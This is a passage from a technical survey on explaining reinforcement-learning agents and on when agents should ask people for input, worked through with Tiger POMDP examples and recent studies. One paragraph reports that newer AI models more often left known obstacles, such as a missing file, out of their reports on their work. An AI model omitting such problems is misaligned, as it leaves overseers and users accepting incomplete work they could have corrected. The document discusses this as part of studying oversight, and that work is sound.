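The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games, scores every step by importance, and keeps the five highest-scoring moments, each with some of the play before and after it. Important moments are often alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new one is more important.

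Amir and Amir asked people to choose which of two Pacman agents should play on their behalf, and paid them a small amount for picking the better player. In the first study, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS raised the odds by a further factor of 4.2 on the hardest comparison, but made no significant difference on the other two. People's confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

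Later studies found more mixed results for HIGHLIGHTS. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what different agents were trying to achieve. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman, but bar charts that split each action value into its sources of reward helped more. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS with a tool that lets people search for clips of a situation they describe. The HIGHLIGHTS users reported more frustration and found it hard to check their ideas about the agent. Three of five abandoned the correct explanation of a change in the agent's behaviour for a broader, only partly correct one.

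A fixed summary also doesn't adapt to what each viewer already understands. In *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024), a program quizzes the user on what the robot will do next, estimates from the answers which policy the user has in mind, and then picks the examples most likely to correct the user's understanding. *PPS* tests this with 30 people, on tasks where the full state is visible. Saulières describes a related method by Soni, in which the type of user is the hidden part of a POMDP.

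All these methods share a weakness that Amir and Amir point out in their own. They calculate importance from the agent's Q-values, so if the agent is badly trained, they may miss moments that a person would consider important.

### Measuring criticality by acting at random

A score based on Q-values is only a prediction of what a mistake would cost. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the cost directly. They define the *true criticality* of time $t$ as the expected loss of reward if the agent acts at random for $n$ steps and then goes back to its policy:

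$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

Here $R$ is the total discounted reward from time $t$ onwards and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the random steps inserted. To estimate the expected loss in reward, they save the simulator at time $t$, let the agent play on, then return to the saved point many times with different random actions and average the results.

Measuring true criticality is far too slow to do live, so Grushin and colleagues pair it with a quick substitute, such as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. They collect both measurements at 1,000 moments and work out how high the true criticality could plausibly be for each value of the substitute. From this they calculate a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take, with about 95% confidence, before its expected loss exceeds a limit set by the user. A user can act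 more easily on a margin such as "four random moves before you lose a point" than on a raw difference in Q-values.

Grushin and colleagues tested the margins on Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, with agents trained by two algorithms, A3C and APE-X. For the A3C agent, 47% of deaths came immediately after a moment in the riskiest 5% by the quick score, compared with 22% for the APE-X agent. Both are well above the 5% expected by chance, and they suggest that a person who supervised only 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. That seems optimistic for live supervision, because the percentages are for the last step before death, when a person would have almost no time to react. Their method looks better suited to reviewing recorded games, and they list a user study as future work.

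Their definition also gives odd results for bad policies. If the agent is about to make a fatal move anyway, random actions would be little or no worse, so true criticality is low just when help is most needed. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the quick score usually stays high in such cases.

Other methods learn which moments matter. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones as often as possible without changing the final reward. The critical steps are those where the network has to keep the agent's action.

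Agents built on language models seem at first to contradict the entropy formula of Huang and colleagues. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 decision points, it sampled several possible actions, continued from each one, and measured how much the final reward varied. The choice of action made almost no difference to the reward at more than half of these points. Action entropy tended to be higher at the others.

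Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a critical state. Huang and colleagues ask what would happen if the agent acted at random, whereas Shen and colleagues ask what would happen if it took another action it was likely to take. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, an agent that always brakes for a red light is never in a critical state at a red light, because it never does anything else. Low entropy suits someone looking for moments when a mistake would have serious consequences, while someone looking for moments when the agent might well choose a different action would use high entropy.

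### What to compute the score on

These scores are all functions of the state $s$. When part of the state is hidden, a designer can compute them from the latest observation, the true state or the belief, and these choices give different scores.

A one-shot version of Tiger shows this. The agent has heard some sounds and has one action left. It can open the left door, open the right door, or walk away for a reward of 0. If $p$ is the probability it assigns to the tiger being on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of $110p-100$ and opening the left door has an expected reward of $10-110p$. The three values always add up to −90, so their average is −30 whatever the agent believes.

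Suppose the agent has heard two sounds from the left, which gives a belief of 0.970. The best action is to open the right door, with an expected value of 6.7, so the action-value gap on the belief is 36.7. Scoring only the latest sound would give a belief of 0.85, at which the best action is to walk away and the gap is 30. Scoring the true state would give a gap of 40, because one door is certainly worth 10. With a flagging threshold of 35, scoring the latest sound would flag nothing, scoring the true state would flag every decision, and scoring the belief would flag only decisions where one side leads by at least two sounds.

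A score based only on the observation will be the same for two situations that look the same, even if the agent has good reason to treat them differently, as with the robot in look-alike corridors. Selecting varied examples raises the same problem. Every decision in Tiger is made in front of the same two closed doors, so a diversity filter that compared only the visible scene would keep a single clip. The filter would have to compare beliefs or memory vectors instead.

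*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video clips as a baseline for explaining agents with a limited view of a grid world. Its main finding was that people preferred summaries written by a language model to the clips, and identified the agents at least as well with them. These agents choose their actions from the current observation alone. Explaining an agent with a memory would take more than captions of what it currently sees, because the reason for an action may lie several steps back.

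The true state is normally available only in a simulator, after the fact. A score computed from it shows which situations would matter to an agent that knew everything. For example, a search drone may fly past a clump of trees that hides the missing person. If the drone assigns that spot a 2% chance, the gap in value between flying on and turning back is small under its belief but large under the true state. A reviewer can compare the two gaps to find where better sensors would have helped, but it would be unfair to count the flight past the trees as a lapse of skill.

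Methods that restart a simulator implicitly use the true state. If the procedure of Grushin and colleagues were applied to the agent with a belief of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left, each restart would put the tiger back behind the same door. When the tiger is on the left, the agent's choice earns 10 and a random action earns −30 on average, so the measured criticality is 40. In the 3% of cases when the tiger is on the right, the agent's choice earns −100, and the measured criticality is −70. Ranking by this number would therefore put the cases where the agent is about to open the tiger's door at the bottom. Drawing a new hidden state from the belief at each restart fixes this, because the average is then 36.7, the same as the gap computed on the belief.

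To score a planner's belief, a designer uses $Q(b,a)$, which *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) writes as the expected immediate reward under the belief plus the discounted value of the beliefs that may follow. A trained network usually computes no belief, but if it estimates Q-values from its memory, the designer can use those in the formulas instead. The scores then reflect whatever the memory has kept, including any errors.

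### The value of information for one decision

The action-value gap measures what the agent would lose by choosing badly with the information it has. Someone who might supply a missing fact needs to know what the agent would gain from hearing it. For a single decision, the value of learning the hidden state is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\max_a R(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

In the first term, the agent learns the state before picking the best action for it, and the sum averages over the possible states. In the second term, the agent has to pick one action for all of those states. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if one action is best in every state the agent considers possible.

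The value of information goes back to Ronald Howard's work in 1966, as Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) recount in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*. They use a multi-step version that compares an agent that uses its observations with one that ignores them, and their planner saves computing time by skipping observations that are worth little. They also warn that the entropy of a belief does not determine the value of information. Two observations can lead to very different beliefs that call for the same policy, and then it doesn't matter which one the agent receives.

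### Three scores compared

Belief entropy, $-\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, measures how unsure the agent is about the hidden state. It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. It differs from the policy entropy of Huang and colleagues, which measures how varied the agent's actions are. For example, with a belief of 0.5, the one-shot Tiger agent has no idea where the tiger is but is certain it should walk away.

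The table gives all three scores for one-shot Tiger. In the last row, the treasure is gone, and opening the door without the tiger gives −1.

| Belief that the tiger is on the likelier side | Best action | Action-value gap | Belief entropy (bits) | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Walk away | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.85 | Walk away | 30 | 0.61 | 10 |
| 0.970 | Open the other door | 36.7 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
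| 0.995 | Open the other door | 39.4 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, no treasure | Walk away | 33.7 | 1 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the gap and the value of information always add up to 40, because the gap is the value of the best action plus 30 and the value of information is 10 minus the value of the best action. A designer who flagged the decisions with the largest gap would therefore send people the decisions where help was worth least. This relationship is exact only because the average action in Tiger is worth −30 whatever the belief. More generally, a gap cannot stand in for the value of information because action values don't show whether uncertainty comes from a hidden fact or from chance. If the agent faced two slot machines, each with an expected reward of −45 that depended on pure chance, its action values would be the same as in the first row, and so would any score computed from them,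 but there would be no hidden fact to learn.

Other versions of the gap rank the decisions differently again. The gap between the best and worst actions, used in the original HIGHLIGHTS, is 45, 83.5 and 103.4 for the first three rows. The gap between the best and second-best actions, which Septon and colleagues used for Pacman, is 45, 6.5 and 6.7. This second measure makes the decision at 0.5 the most important of the three, because walking away is much better than opening either door. At 0.85 the agent loses only 6.5 by opening the safer-looking door, so the choice is fairly close.

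Entropy falls from 1 to 0.61 between the first two rows, but the value of information stays at 10. Hearing a single sound makes the agent less uncertain but doesn't change what it does, and it still misses out on the treasure. In the last row, entropy is at its maximum, but the value of information is zero because the agent should walk away wherever the tiger is. The gap is fairly large there too, so flagging decisions by either entropy or the gap would interrupt a person unnecessarily.

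The value of information also depends on how reliable it is. One more sound, right 85% of the time, is worth 5.0 at a belief of 0.85, because a sound on the same side would justify opening a door. At a belief of 0.970, one more sound is worth 1.1. At 0.5, it is worth nothing because the agent would walk away whatever it heard, though two sounds together would be worth 5.0. If the person available to answer a question is no more reliable than the agent's own hearing, these figures should be used instead of the value of learning the truth.

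### Matching the score to the purpose

The action-value gap is the best of the three for reviewing whether an agent is competent, provided that it is computed on the agent's belief or memory and the reviewer is shown what the agent knew. It picks out decisions where a bad choice would greatly reduce the expected reward. The most informative of these are those where the value of information is also low, because the agent already had what it needed and missing information cannot explain a bad choice.

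Belief entropy is better for showing people how unsure the agent is. As with probing, the score should cover a specific fact people care about, such as the treasure's location in the T-Maze, rather than the whole hidden state.

When the purpose of flagging is to seek input, the right score is the value of information, which a designer must weigh against the drawbacks of asking. It is also the hardest score to compute, because it requires a belief over the possible hidden states and the value of each action in each of them. An ordinary trained agent provides only one value per action for its current memory. Some agents train in a simulator alongside a *critic*, a network that estimates values and can see the hidden state. Such a critic could provide rough estimates of the missing values if its developers kept it after training and it scored individual actions.

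There is still a good case for using plain entropy when the reward model might be wrong. Suppose Tiger's designers had mistakenly set the penalty for meeting the tiger at 5 instead of 100. At a belief of 0.85, the agent would calculate that opening the door was worth 7.75 and that learning the truth was worth only 2.25, when learning the truth is really worth 10. It would probably not ask, and it would meet the tiger 15% of the time. Its belief entropy would still be 0.61 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on the rewards. Errors in the reward model distort a flag based on the value of information, even though a human check might be meant to catch those errors. Badly learned Q-values cause the same problem. Entropy needs only a probability for the hidden fact, which a probe may be able to supply, but it also raises some pointless flags, as in the case with no treasure. A wrong sensor model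 distorts the belief and therefore all three scores, including entropy.

### Tolerance that varies by place

A fixed entropy threshold applies the same limit on uncertainty everywhere. A boat in the middle of a lake can misjudge its position by several metres without harm, but the same error beside a fountain may cause a collision. *Enhancing Robot Navigation Policies with Task-Specific Uncertainty Managements* (Puthumanaillam, Padrao and colleagues, 2025) presents GUIDE, a method in which the tolerated uncertainty varies by location and task.

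GUIDE starts from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "navigate to the dock". It produces a map that gives each location $l$ a number for the task $\tau$:

$$U^\tau(l) = w_\Phi\,\Phi^\tau(l) + w_C\,C^\tau(l) + w_E\,E(l)$$

The three terms represent the location's relevance to the task, constraints such as areas to avoid, and features of the environment. The weights $w$ set how much each term counts. In the longer account, *GUIDEd Agents* (2024), a model trained to match pictures with text compares each patch of an overhead image with the parts of the instruction. The agent then learns a policy that receives the map's value at its current location and its uncertainty about where it is, in addition to its usual input.

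Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested GUIDE on a real boat on a lake with fountains, running 50 trials for each type of task. By default the boat relied on noisy position estimates. It could request an exact GPS position, but each request carried a penalty that represented the risk of detection on a stealth mission. When the task was to circle a fountain, GUIDE achieved 83.7% completion. An agent penalized equally for uncertainty everywhere achieved 51.6%, and one with a hand-made rule to use GPS near obstacles and other critical areas achieved 49.6%. When the task was just to avoid an area, GUIDE's lead over the uniform penalty was much smaller (88.7% to 83.2%).

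These results suggest that it helps to be selective about where to reduce uncertainty. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the map, because the standard agent in the comparison had neither the map nor the reading of its own uncertainty. GUIDE's developers trained the map to match reviewed reference maps from simulated runs, so it reflects a judgement about where precision matters rather than a calculation of the value of information. That makes it a useful compromise when plain entropy would raise too many flags and nobody has reliable values for every action in every hidden state.

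Using such a map for flagging requires knowing what its numbers mean. Puthumanaillam and colleagues define them as the acceptable level of uncertainty, but also describe them as the opposite, how critical it is to keep uncertainty low. The formula fits the second description better, since its terms grow with a location's relevance and constraints. A policy can learn to use the numbers under either meaning. But if high numbers mark the critical places, a rule that raised a flag whenever the boat's uncertainty exceeded the number on the map would raise flags in open water and tolerate the most uncertainty beside the fountains.

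## Deciding when to ask a person for input

An agent should ask for input when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking, which includes the interruption to the person as well as any delay to the agent. If a question $q$ costs $c$ and its possible answers are $y$, the agent should ask when

$$\sum_y \Pr(y \mid b,q)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b) \;>\; c$$

Here $V(b)$ is the expected reward of the best action under the belief $b$, and $b_y$ is the belief after the answer $y$. The left-hand side is the value of information, in a form that also covers answers that leave the agent partly unsure. Somebody has to choose the cost, in the same units as the reward. In Tiger, a cost of 2 means one interruption is as bad as losing a fifth of the treasure.

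### Asking in Tiger

Suppose the agent in one-shot Tiger can ask a person where the tiger is before it opens a door or walks away. The table gives the expected gain from the answer, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

| Belief that the tiger is on the likelier side | Expected reward without asking | Gain if the person is always right | Gain if the person is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
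| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 0.970 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.995 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the person is always right and asking a question reduces the reward by 2, the agent should ask at beliefs of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970. At 0.995 it should open the door without asking, because the answer would raise its expected reward by only 0.6. The cut-off is a belief of 0.982.

The pattern is different if the person is right only 80% of the time. At a belief of 0.5, an answer raises the belief in one side to 0.8. Opening the other door would still have an expected reward of −12, so the agent walks away whatever the person says, and the answer is worth nothing. At 0.85, the person names the likelier side 71% of the time, which raises the belief to 0.958 and makes opening a door worth 5.4. If the person names the other side, the agent walks away, as it would have without asking. The answer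 is therefore worth 71% of 5.4, or 3.8, on average. At 0.970, the agent would open a door without asking, so the answer changes what it does only if the person disagrees and it walks away instead. Averaged over all answers, the gain is just 0.5.

With a penalty of 2 for asking, the agent should ask this person at 0.85 but not at the other three beliefs. If it asked when most uncertain, it would ask at 0.5, where this person's answer is useless. Asking for a single answer at 0.5 would be worthwhile only if the person were right more than 92.7% of the time.

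### People as costly, fallible sensors

Roboticists have treated human helpers as a kind of sensor. In 2007, Nicholas Armstrong-Crews and Manuela Veloso introduced *oracular POMDPs*, in which the agent can accept a penalty to have an oracle reveal the true state. Stephanie Rosenthal and Veloso later modelled the people a robot meets on its way, including the chance that they are unavailable and the burden of interrupting them. In a POMDP, the observation function includes the chances that a person replies and that the reply is mistaken, and the reward function includes a penalty for the interruption.

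A person's availability can matter as much as their accuracy. If the all-knowing person replies only half the time, and each request carries a penalty of 2 whether or not they reply, the expected gain from asking at a belief of 0.970 falls from 3.3 to 1.7. This is less than the penalty, so the agent should no longer ask at that belief.

An agent that treats a fallible person as infallible can do worse than one that never asks. Suppose the agent has a belief of 0.970 about which door to open, but it asks a person, which reduces its reward by 2, and opens the door they recommend because it wrongly assumes they are always right. The person is right 80% of the time, so the expected reward is −12, or −14 after subtracting the 2 for asking. The agent would have received 6.7 on average by acting on what it had already heard.

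Asking two fallible people can be worthwhile even when asking one is not. At a belief of 0.5, two independent helpers who are each right 80% of the time will agree 68% of the time. When they agree, the belief reaches 0.941 and opening a door is worth 3.5, so the two answers together are worth 2.4 on average. If each question reduces the agent's reward by 1, the agent should ask both people. But an agent that evaluates one question at a time will ask neither, because the first answer has no value on its own. Independence matters too, because someone asked twice will probably repeat the same mistake.

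### Triggers for trained agents

A trained network that computes no belief cannot evaluate the rule directly, so designers give it a simpler trigger. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of the *return*, which is the total discounted reward from the present onwards. High variance means the run could still go very well or very badly. The paper's agent, HULA, asks an expert when the variance reaches a threshold, then carries out the action the expert recommends.

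To estimate the variance, HULA learns a second quantity alongside the Q-value: $M(s,a)$, the expected square of the return. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$ and next action $a'$, training moves $M(s,a)$ towards

$$r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a')$$

This comes from squaring the sum of $r$ and the discounted return that follows. (The formula printed in Singi and colleagues' paper lacks the factor $r$ in the middle term.) Subtracting $Q(s,a)^2$ from $M(s,a)$ gives the variance. The method's main attraction is that it needs no expert during training.

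Singi and colleagues tested HULA in small grid worlds, with an expert that was always right. In the partially observable grid, the expert sees everything, but the agent sees only a five-by-five patch around itself, so some places look identical to it. HULA's estimates identified seven of the ten states with the highest true variance. They also compared HULA with an agent that had learned when to call the expert by doing so during training, with a penalty for each call. HULA collected more reward with a budget of about two to eight calls, and the two did equally well with larger budgets.

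The comparison agent did better than HULA in a fully visible grid with a risky shortcut. It had learned to head for places where it could get help, whereas HULA had trained alone and tended to avoid them. An agent that starts asking only after training will plan its route as if no help were coming. But each comparison agent in the fully visible grids made about 70,000 calls to the expert during training, far too many for a human to answer.

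The experts in these tests told the agent what to do, while the helper in Tiger gives it a fact. A lost robot that is told where it is can plan the rest of its route, but one that is only told "go left" may have to ask again at the next step.

Tiger shows that the variance trigger detects the risks an agent is about to take but misses the rewards it gives up by being cautious. At beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85, the one-shot agent walks away and is certain to receive 0. The variance is therefore zero and the agent never asks, although an answer from a person who knows the true state would be worth 10. At beliefs of 0.970 and 0.995, the agent opens a door, and the variance is 354 and 66 respectively. A threshold of 50 would make it ask in both cases, even though the answer at 0.995 is worth only 0.6.

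Variance also reflects both hidden facts and chance. In the fully visible grids, the agent knows where it is, but the slippery floor often sends it in a random direction, which no extra information could prevent. The expert helped because its recommended moves never slipped, an advantage few human advisers could offer.

Singi and colleagues also describe two earlier triggers, both of which use expert help during training. RCMP trains several value functions and asks when they disagree, which suggests that the agent has had too little experience of the situation. This is a sensible trigger for missing experience but a poor one for hidden state. In Tiger, well-trained value functions would all agree that opening a door at a belief of 0.85 is worth −6.5, and the agent would walk away without asking. PAINT, which Xie and colleagues published in 2022, learns to recognise irreversible states and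 asks when the agent can't avoid entering one. This targets mistakes that later help can't fix, but like variance it doesn't account for missed opportunities.

Spielberg and Azaria proposed in 2022 that the person should help decide when the agent asks for advice. Before training starts, the person hints at which parts of the environment are critical, and the agent then asks for more advice there. The hints don't depend on the agent's own value estimates, which are unreliable early in training. This could help agents that cannot see the full state, because a person may know about dangers that the agent cannot represent.

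### Language models that estimate the value of a question

For an assistant built on a language model, the hidden state is often the user's preferences. A request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether a layover is acceptable. Two methods from 2026 apply the ask-or-act rule to such requests, taking the probabilities from the language model.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model first gives a probability to each thing the user might want. At every turn, it proposes a few closed questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each possibility, and re-estimates its probabilities as if it had heard each answer. The agent then calculates how much better its best action would be after asking each question, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is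 above zero.

They compared this method with four others. One never asks, one asks a fixed number of questions, and one lets the model decide when it has enough information. The fourth, the strongest of them, keeps asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, but the best threshold changes with the task and the burden of asking, so someone has to tune it.

The test that varied the cost most widely combined two guessing games. In one, a correct guess at one of 100 animals earns 1. In the other, the agent reads a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, and a correct diagnosis from 15 diseases earns 10. The combined score works out as the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, less the cost of the questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

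| Cost per question | Best alternative after tuning | Its score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The method, which needed no tuning, beat every tuned alternative at the three lower costs but lost at the higher ones. If the model's estimates were accurate, an agent that asked only when the expected gain exceeded the cost would do at least as well on average as one that never asked. The negative score at a cost of 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

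They report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their tables also show some narrower losses. For instance, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40 on the combined games, against 14.14 for value of information. With a cost of 0.05, the best policy in online shopping was to ask nothing.

The agent should also ask more when more is at stake, and with Gemini it did. Raising the penalty per question from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the average number of questions from 8.5 to 4.2 in the animal game, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 for diagnoses. With GPT-4.1, however, the average in the animal game barely fell, from 11.8 to 11.5. Dong and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with a pair of dialogues. In the diagnosis, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold stops after nine questions and wrongly diagnoses irritable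 bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information agent continues to question 13 and correctly diagnoses constipation. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stops earlier than the threshold agent. The averages don't show this pattern for either model. The value-of-information agent asked more questions than the threshold agent in both games with GPT-4.1, and fewer in both with Gemini.

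*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which can handle wishes too varied to list in advance. A language model writes a few descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. To estimate a question's value, REVOIR picks one description at random, weighted by score, and has the model write the answer that such a user would give. It then updates the descriptions and has the model rate the best action. REVOIR repeats this process and averages the ratings. It asks the question only if the average, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting immediately.

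One test used ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that chose whichever question would reduce uncertainty most, and with one that kept asking until the entropy of its belief had fallen far enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, these two versions produced answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This supports the lesson from Tiger, since all three kept track of the user's likely wishes and differed mainly in how they decided whether to ask.

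The other test, ADAPT, puts the agent in a simulated kitchen, where it cooks for a user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users it had examples of. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

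The decision about when to ask can't explain all of that lead, because REVOIR also writes down the preferences it has inferred and plans from them, and this version had examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50% of preferences, about the same as the agent that always asked, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions. That is better evidence that it skipped the right ones.

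Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together, as with the two fallible helpers in Tiger. REVOIR's users were also simulated. In a check on the question-answering test, human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer.

### When the person can correct the agent afterwards

Sometimes the agent can learn what it needs by acting. If an assistant answers the wrong version of a question, the user can correct it. REVOIR adds the expected benefit of this correction to the value of acting and subtracts the effort the correction takes.

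Tiger shows when this makes sense. Suppose a person who can see behind the doors watches the agent and stops it whenever it reaches for the wrong one. Being stopped reduces the agent's reward by 2, the same as asking a question, and the agent then opens the other door. At a belief of 0.5, the agent needs stopping half the time, so acting at once earns 9 on average, compared with 8 for asking first. At 0.970, acting earns 9.9 on average. The agent should never ask, because every question reduces its reward by 2, while acting does so only when the agent is wrong.

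That conclusion depends on the watcher being quick enough to catch the agent's mistakes. If the watcher misses more than about 2% of them, asking first is better at a belief of 0.5. At a belief of 0.970, acting first is still better even if the watcher misses half the mistakes, because the agent rarely makes one. The calculation also leaves out the effort of watching, which may be greater than the effort of answering an occasional question.

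Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the question-answering test with and without user corrections, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while that total rose for every other method.

### Asking too much and too little

An agent that asks too often wastes people's time, and they may start to answer carelessly or ignore it. Neither 2026 method accounts for this well. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although the tenth in a row is probably more annoying than the first. REVOIR's question-answering test penalizes only messages over a word limit, so a short question carries no penalty. Dong and colleagues add that some questions involve sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and that users should be free to decline to answer them.

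An agent can ask too little even if it follows the rule exactly, because the rule depends on its belief. Suppose the Tiger agent overestimates its hearing accuracy as 85% when it is actually 65%. After three sounds from the left, it computes a belief of 0.995 that the tiger is there. It calculates that an all-knowing person's answer would add only 0.6 to its expected reward, less than the 2 that asking would deduct, so it opens the right door without asking. The correct belief is 0.865, which gives opening the door an expected reward of −4.9, so the agent should have asked. An assistant that has never considered that the user might want non-dairy milk will likewise find no value in asking about milk. A person who relies on the agent to ask should not take its silence as proof that it has enough information.

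Language models don't reliably make up for this by thinking longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini do increasing amounts of reasoning before each step and let it decide whether to ask for clarification. Above the "low" reasoning setting, it asked very rarely and its answers improved little. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they first understood it.

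Developers of newer models treat asking as a skill to improve. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a model that fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. That is close to the condition a question must meet to have any value. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. Working while it waits reduces the delay a question causes, but not the interruption to the person. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model asks when it should.

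An agent can also keep a person from helping by leaving a problem out of its report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Citing OpenAI's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles. Someone who could have supplied the file in a minute may then accept the work without knowing it was missing. A better estimate of the agent's own uncertainty would not be enough to fix this, because the agent has already met the obstacle. OpenAI found that instructions added in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models can report such obstacles when told to.

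## Telling people what the agent believes and how sure it is

Someone who acts on an agent's advice needs to know how far to rely on it. A bare recommendation doesn't show whether it is based on strong evidence or little more than a guess. A planner that computes a belief already has the relevant probabilities, so the remaining task is to put them into sentences people can use. For *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) built a system that does this and tested it on people.

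In their task, a simulated robot scouts the buildings of a foreign town ahead of a human teammate. It has a camera that can detect gunmen, a microphone, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The robot scans each building, updates its belief about the danger inside, and declares the building safe or dangerous. The teammate then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in.

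### A sentence for each part of the model

Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each part of the POMDP, and the robot fills in the blanks from its model as it runs. The right-hand column applies the same idea to the Tiger problem.

| Part of the model | Example from the scouting task | Tiger, after one sound from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I think the doctor's office is safe" | "I will listen again" |
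| Belief | "I am 67% confident about this assessment" | "I am 85% confident that the tiger is on the left" |
| Likely outcome | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" | "There is a 15% probability that the right door hides the tiger" |
| Observation | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals" | "I heard the tiger on the left" |
| Sensor reliability | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time" | "My hearing is wrong 15% of the time" |
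| Reward | "The protective gear will slow you down a little" | "The right door may bring treasure, but it may bring the tiger" |

The 67% is simply the belief that the doctor's office is safe. To get the 33%, the robot takes the chance of injury in each possible state and averages these chances, weighted by its belief. If danger always injures an unprotected person and a safe building never does, the result is

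$$\sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(\text{injury} \mid s, \text{no gear}) = 0.67 \times 0 + 0.33 \times 1 = 0.33$$

If an unsafe office led to injury only half the time, the chance of injury would fall to 16.5%, but the robot would still be 67% confident that the office was safe.

The sensor-reliability figure comes from the observation function. It is the probability of observing anything other than "gunmen" when gunmen are present. This figure describes the camera in general and is easy to confuse with the chance of injury, which describes one building. In Tiger, the error rate of the agent's hearing and the chance of meeting the tiger are both 15% after one sound. After a second sound from the same side, the chance of meeting the tiger falls to 3%, but the error rate stays at 15%.

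For the reward sentence, the robot computes a separate expected reward for each goal, such as keeping the teammate alive or saving time. It then picks a favourable or unfavourable sentence based only on whether that number is positive or negative, ignoring its size. In Tiger, opening the right door after one sound from the left has an expected gain of 8.5 from the treasure and an expected loss of 15 from the tiger. After two sounds, the expected gain is 9.7 and the expected loss is 3.0. The robot would say the same thing both times, even though opening the door would lose reward on average in the first case and gain it in the second.

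### The scouting experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people online and analysed data from 202. Each person worked with one version of the robot for three missions of eight buildings. The gear took 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off, but anyone who met danger without it "died" and had to search the whole town again. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes reported that a dangerous building was safe.

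Some people received only the robot's recommendation. Others also received readings from the NBC sensor and the camera, readings from those two and the microphone, or the robot's stated confidence. The averages for the unreliable robot were:

| | Recommendation only | Two readings | Three readings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
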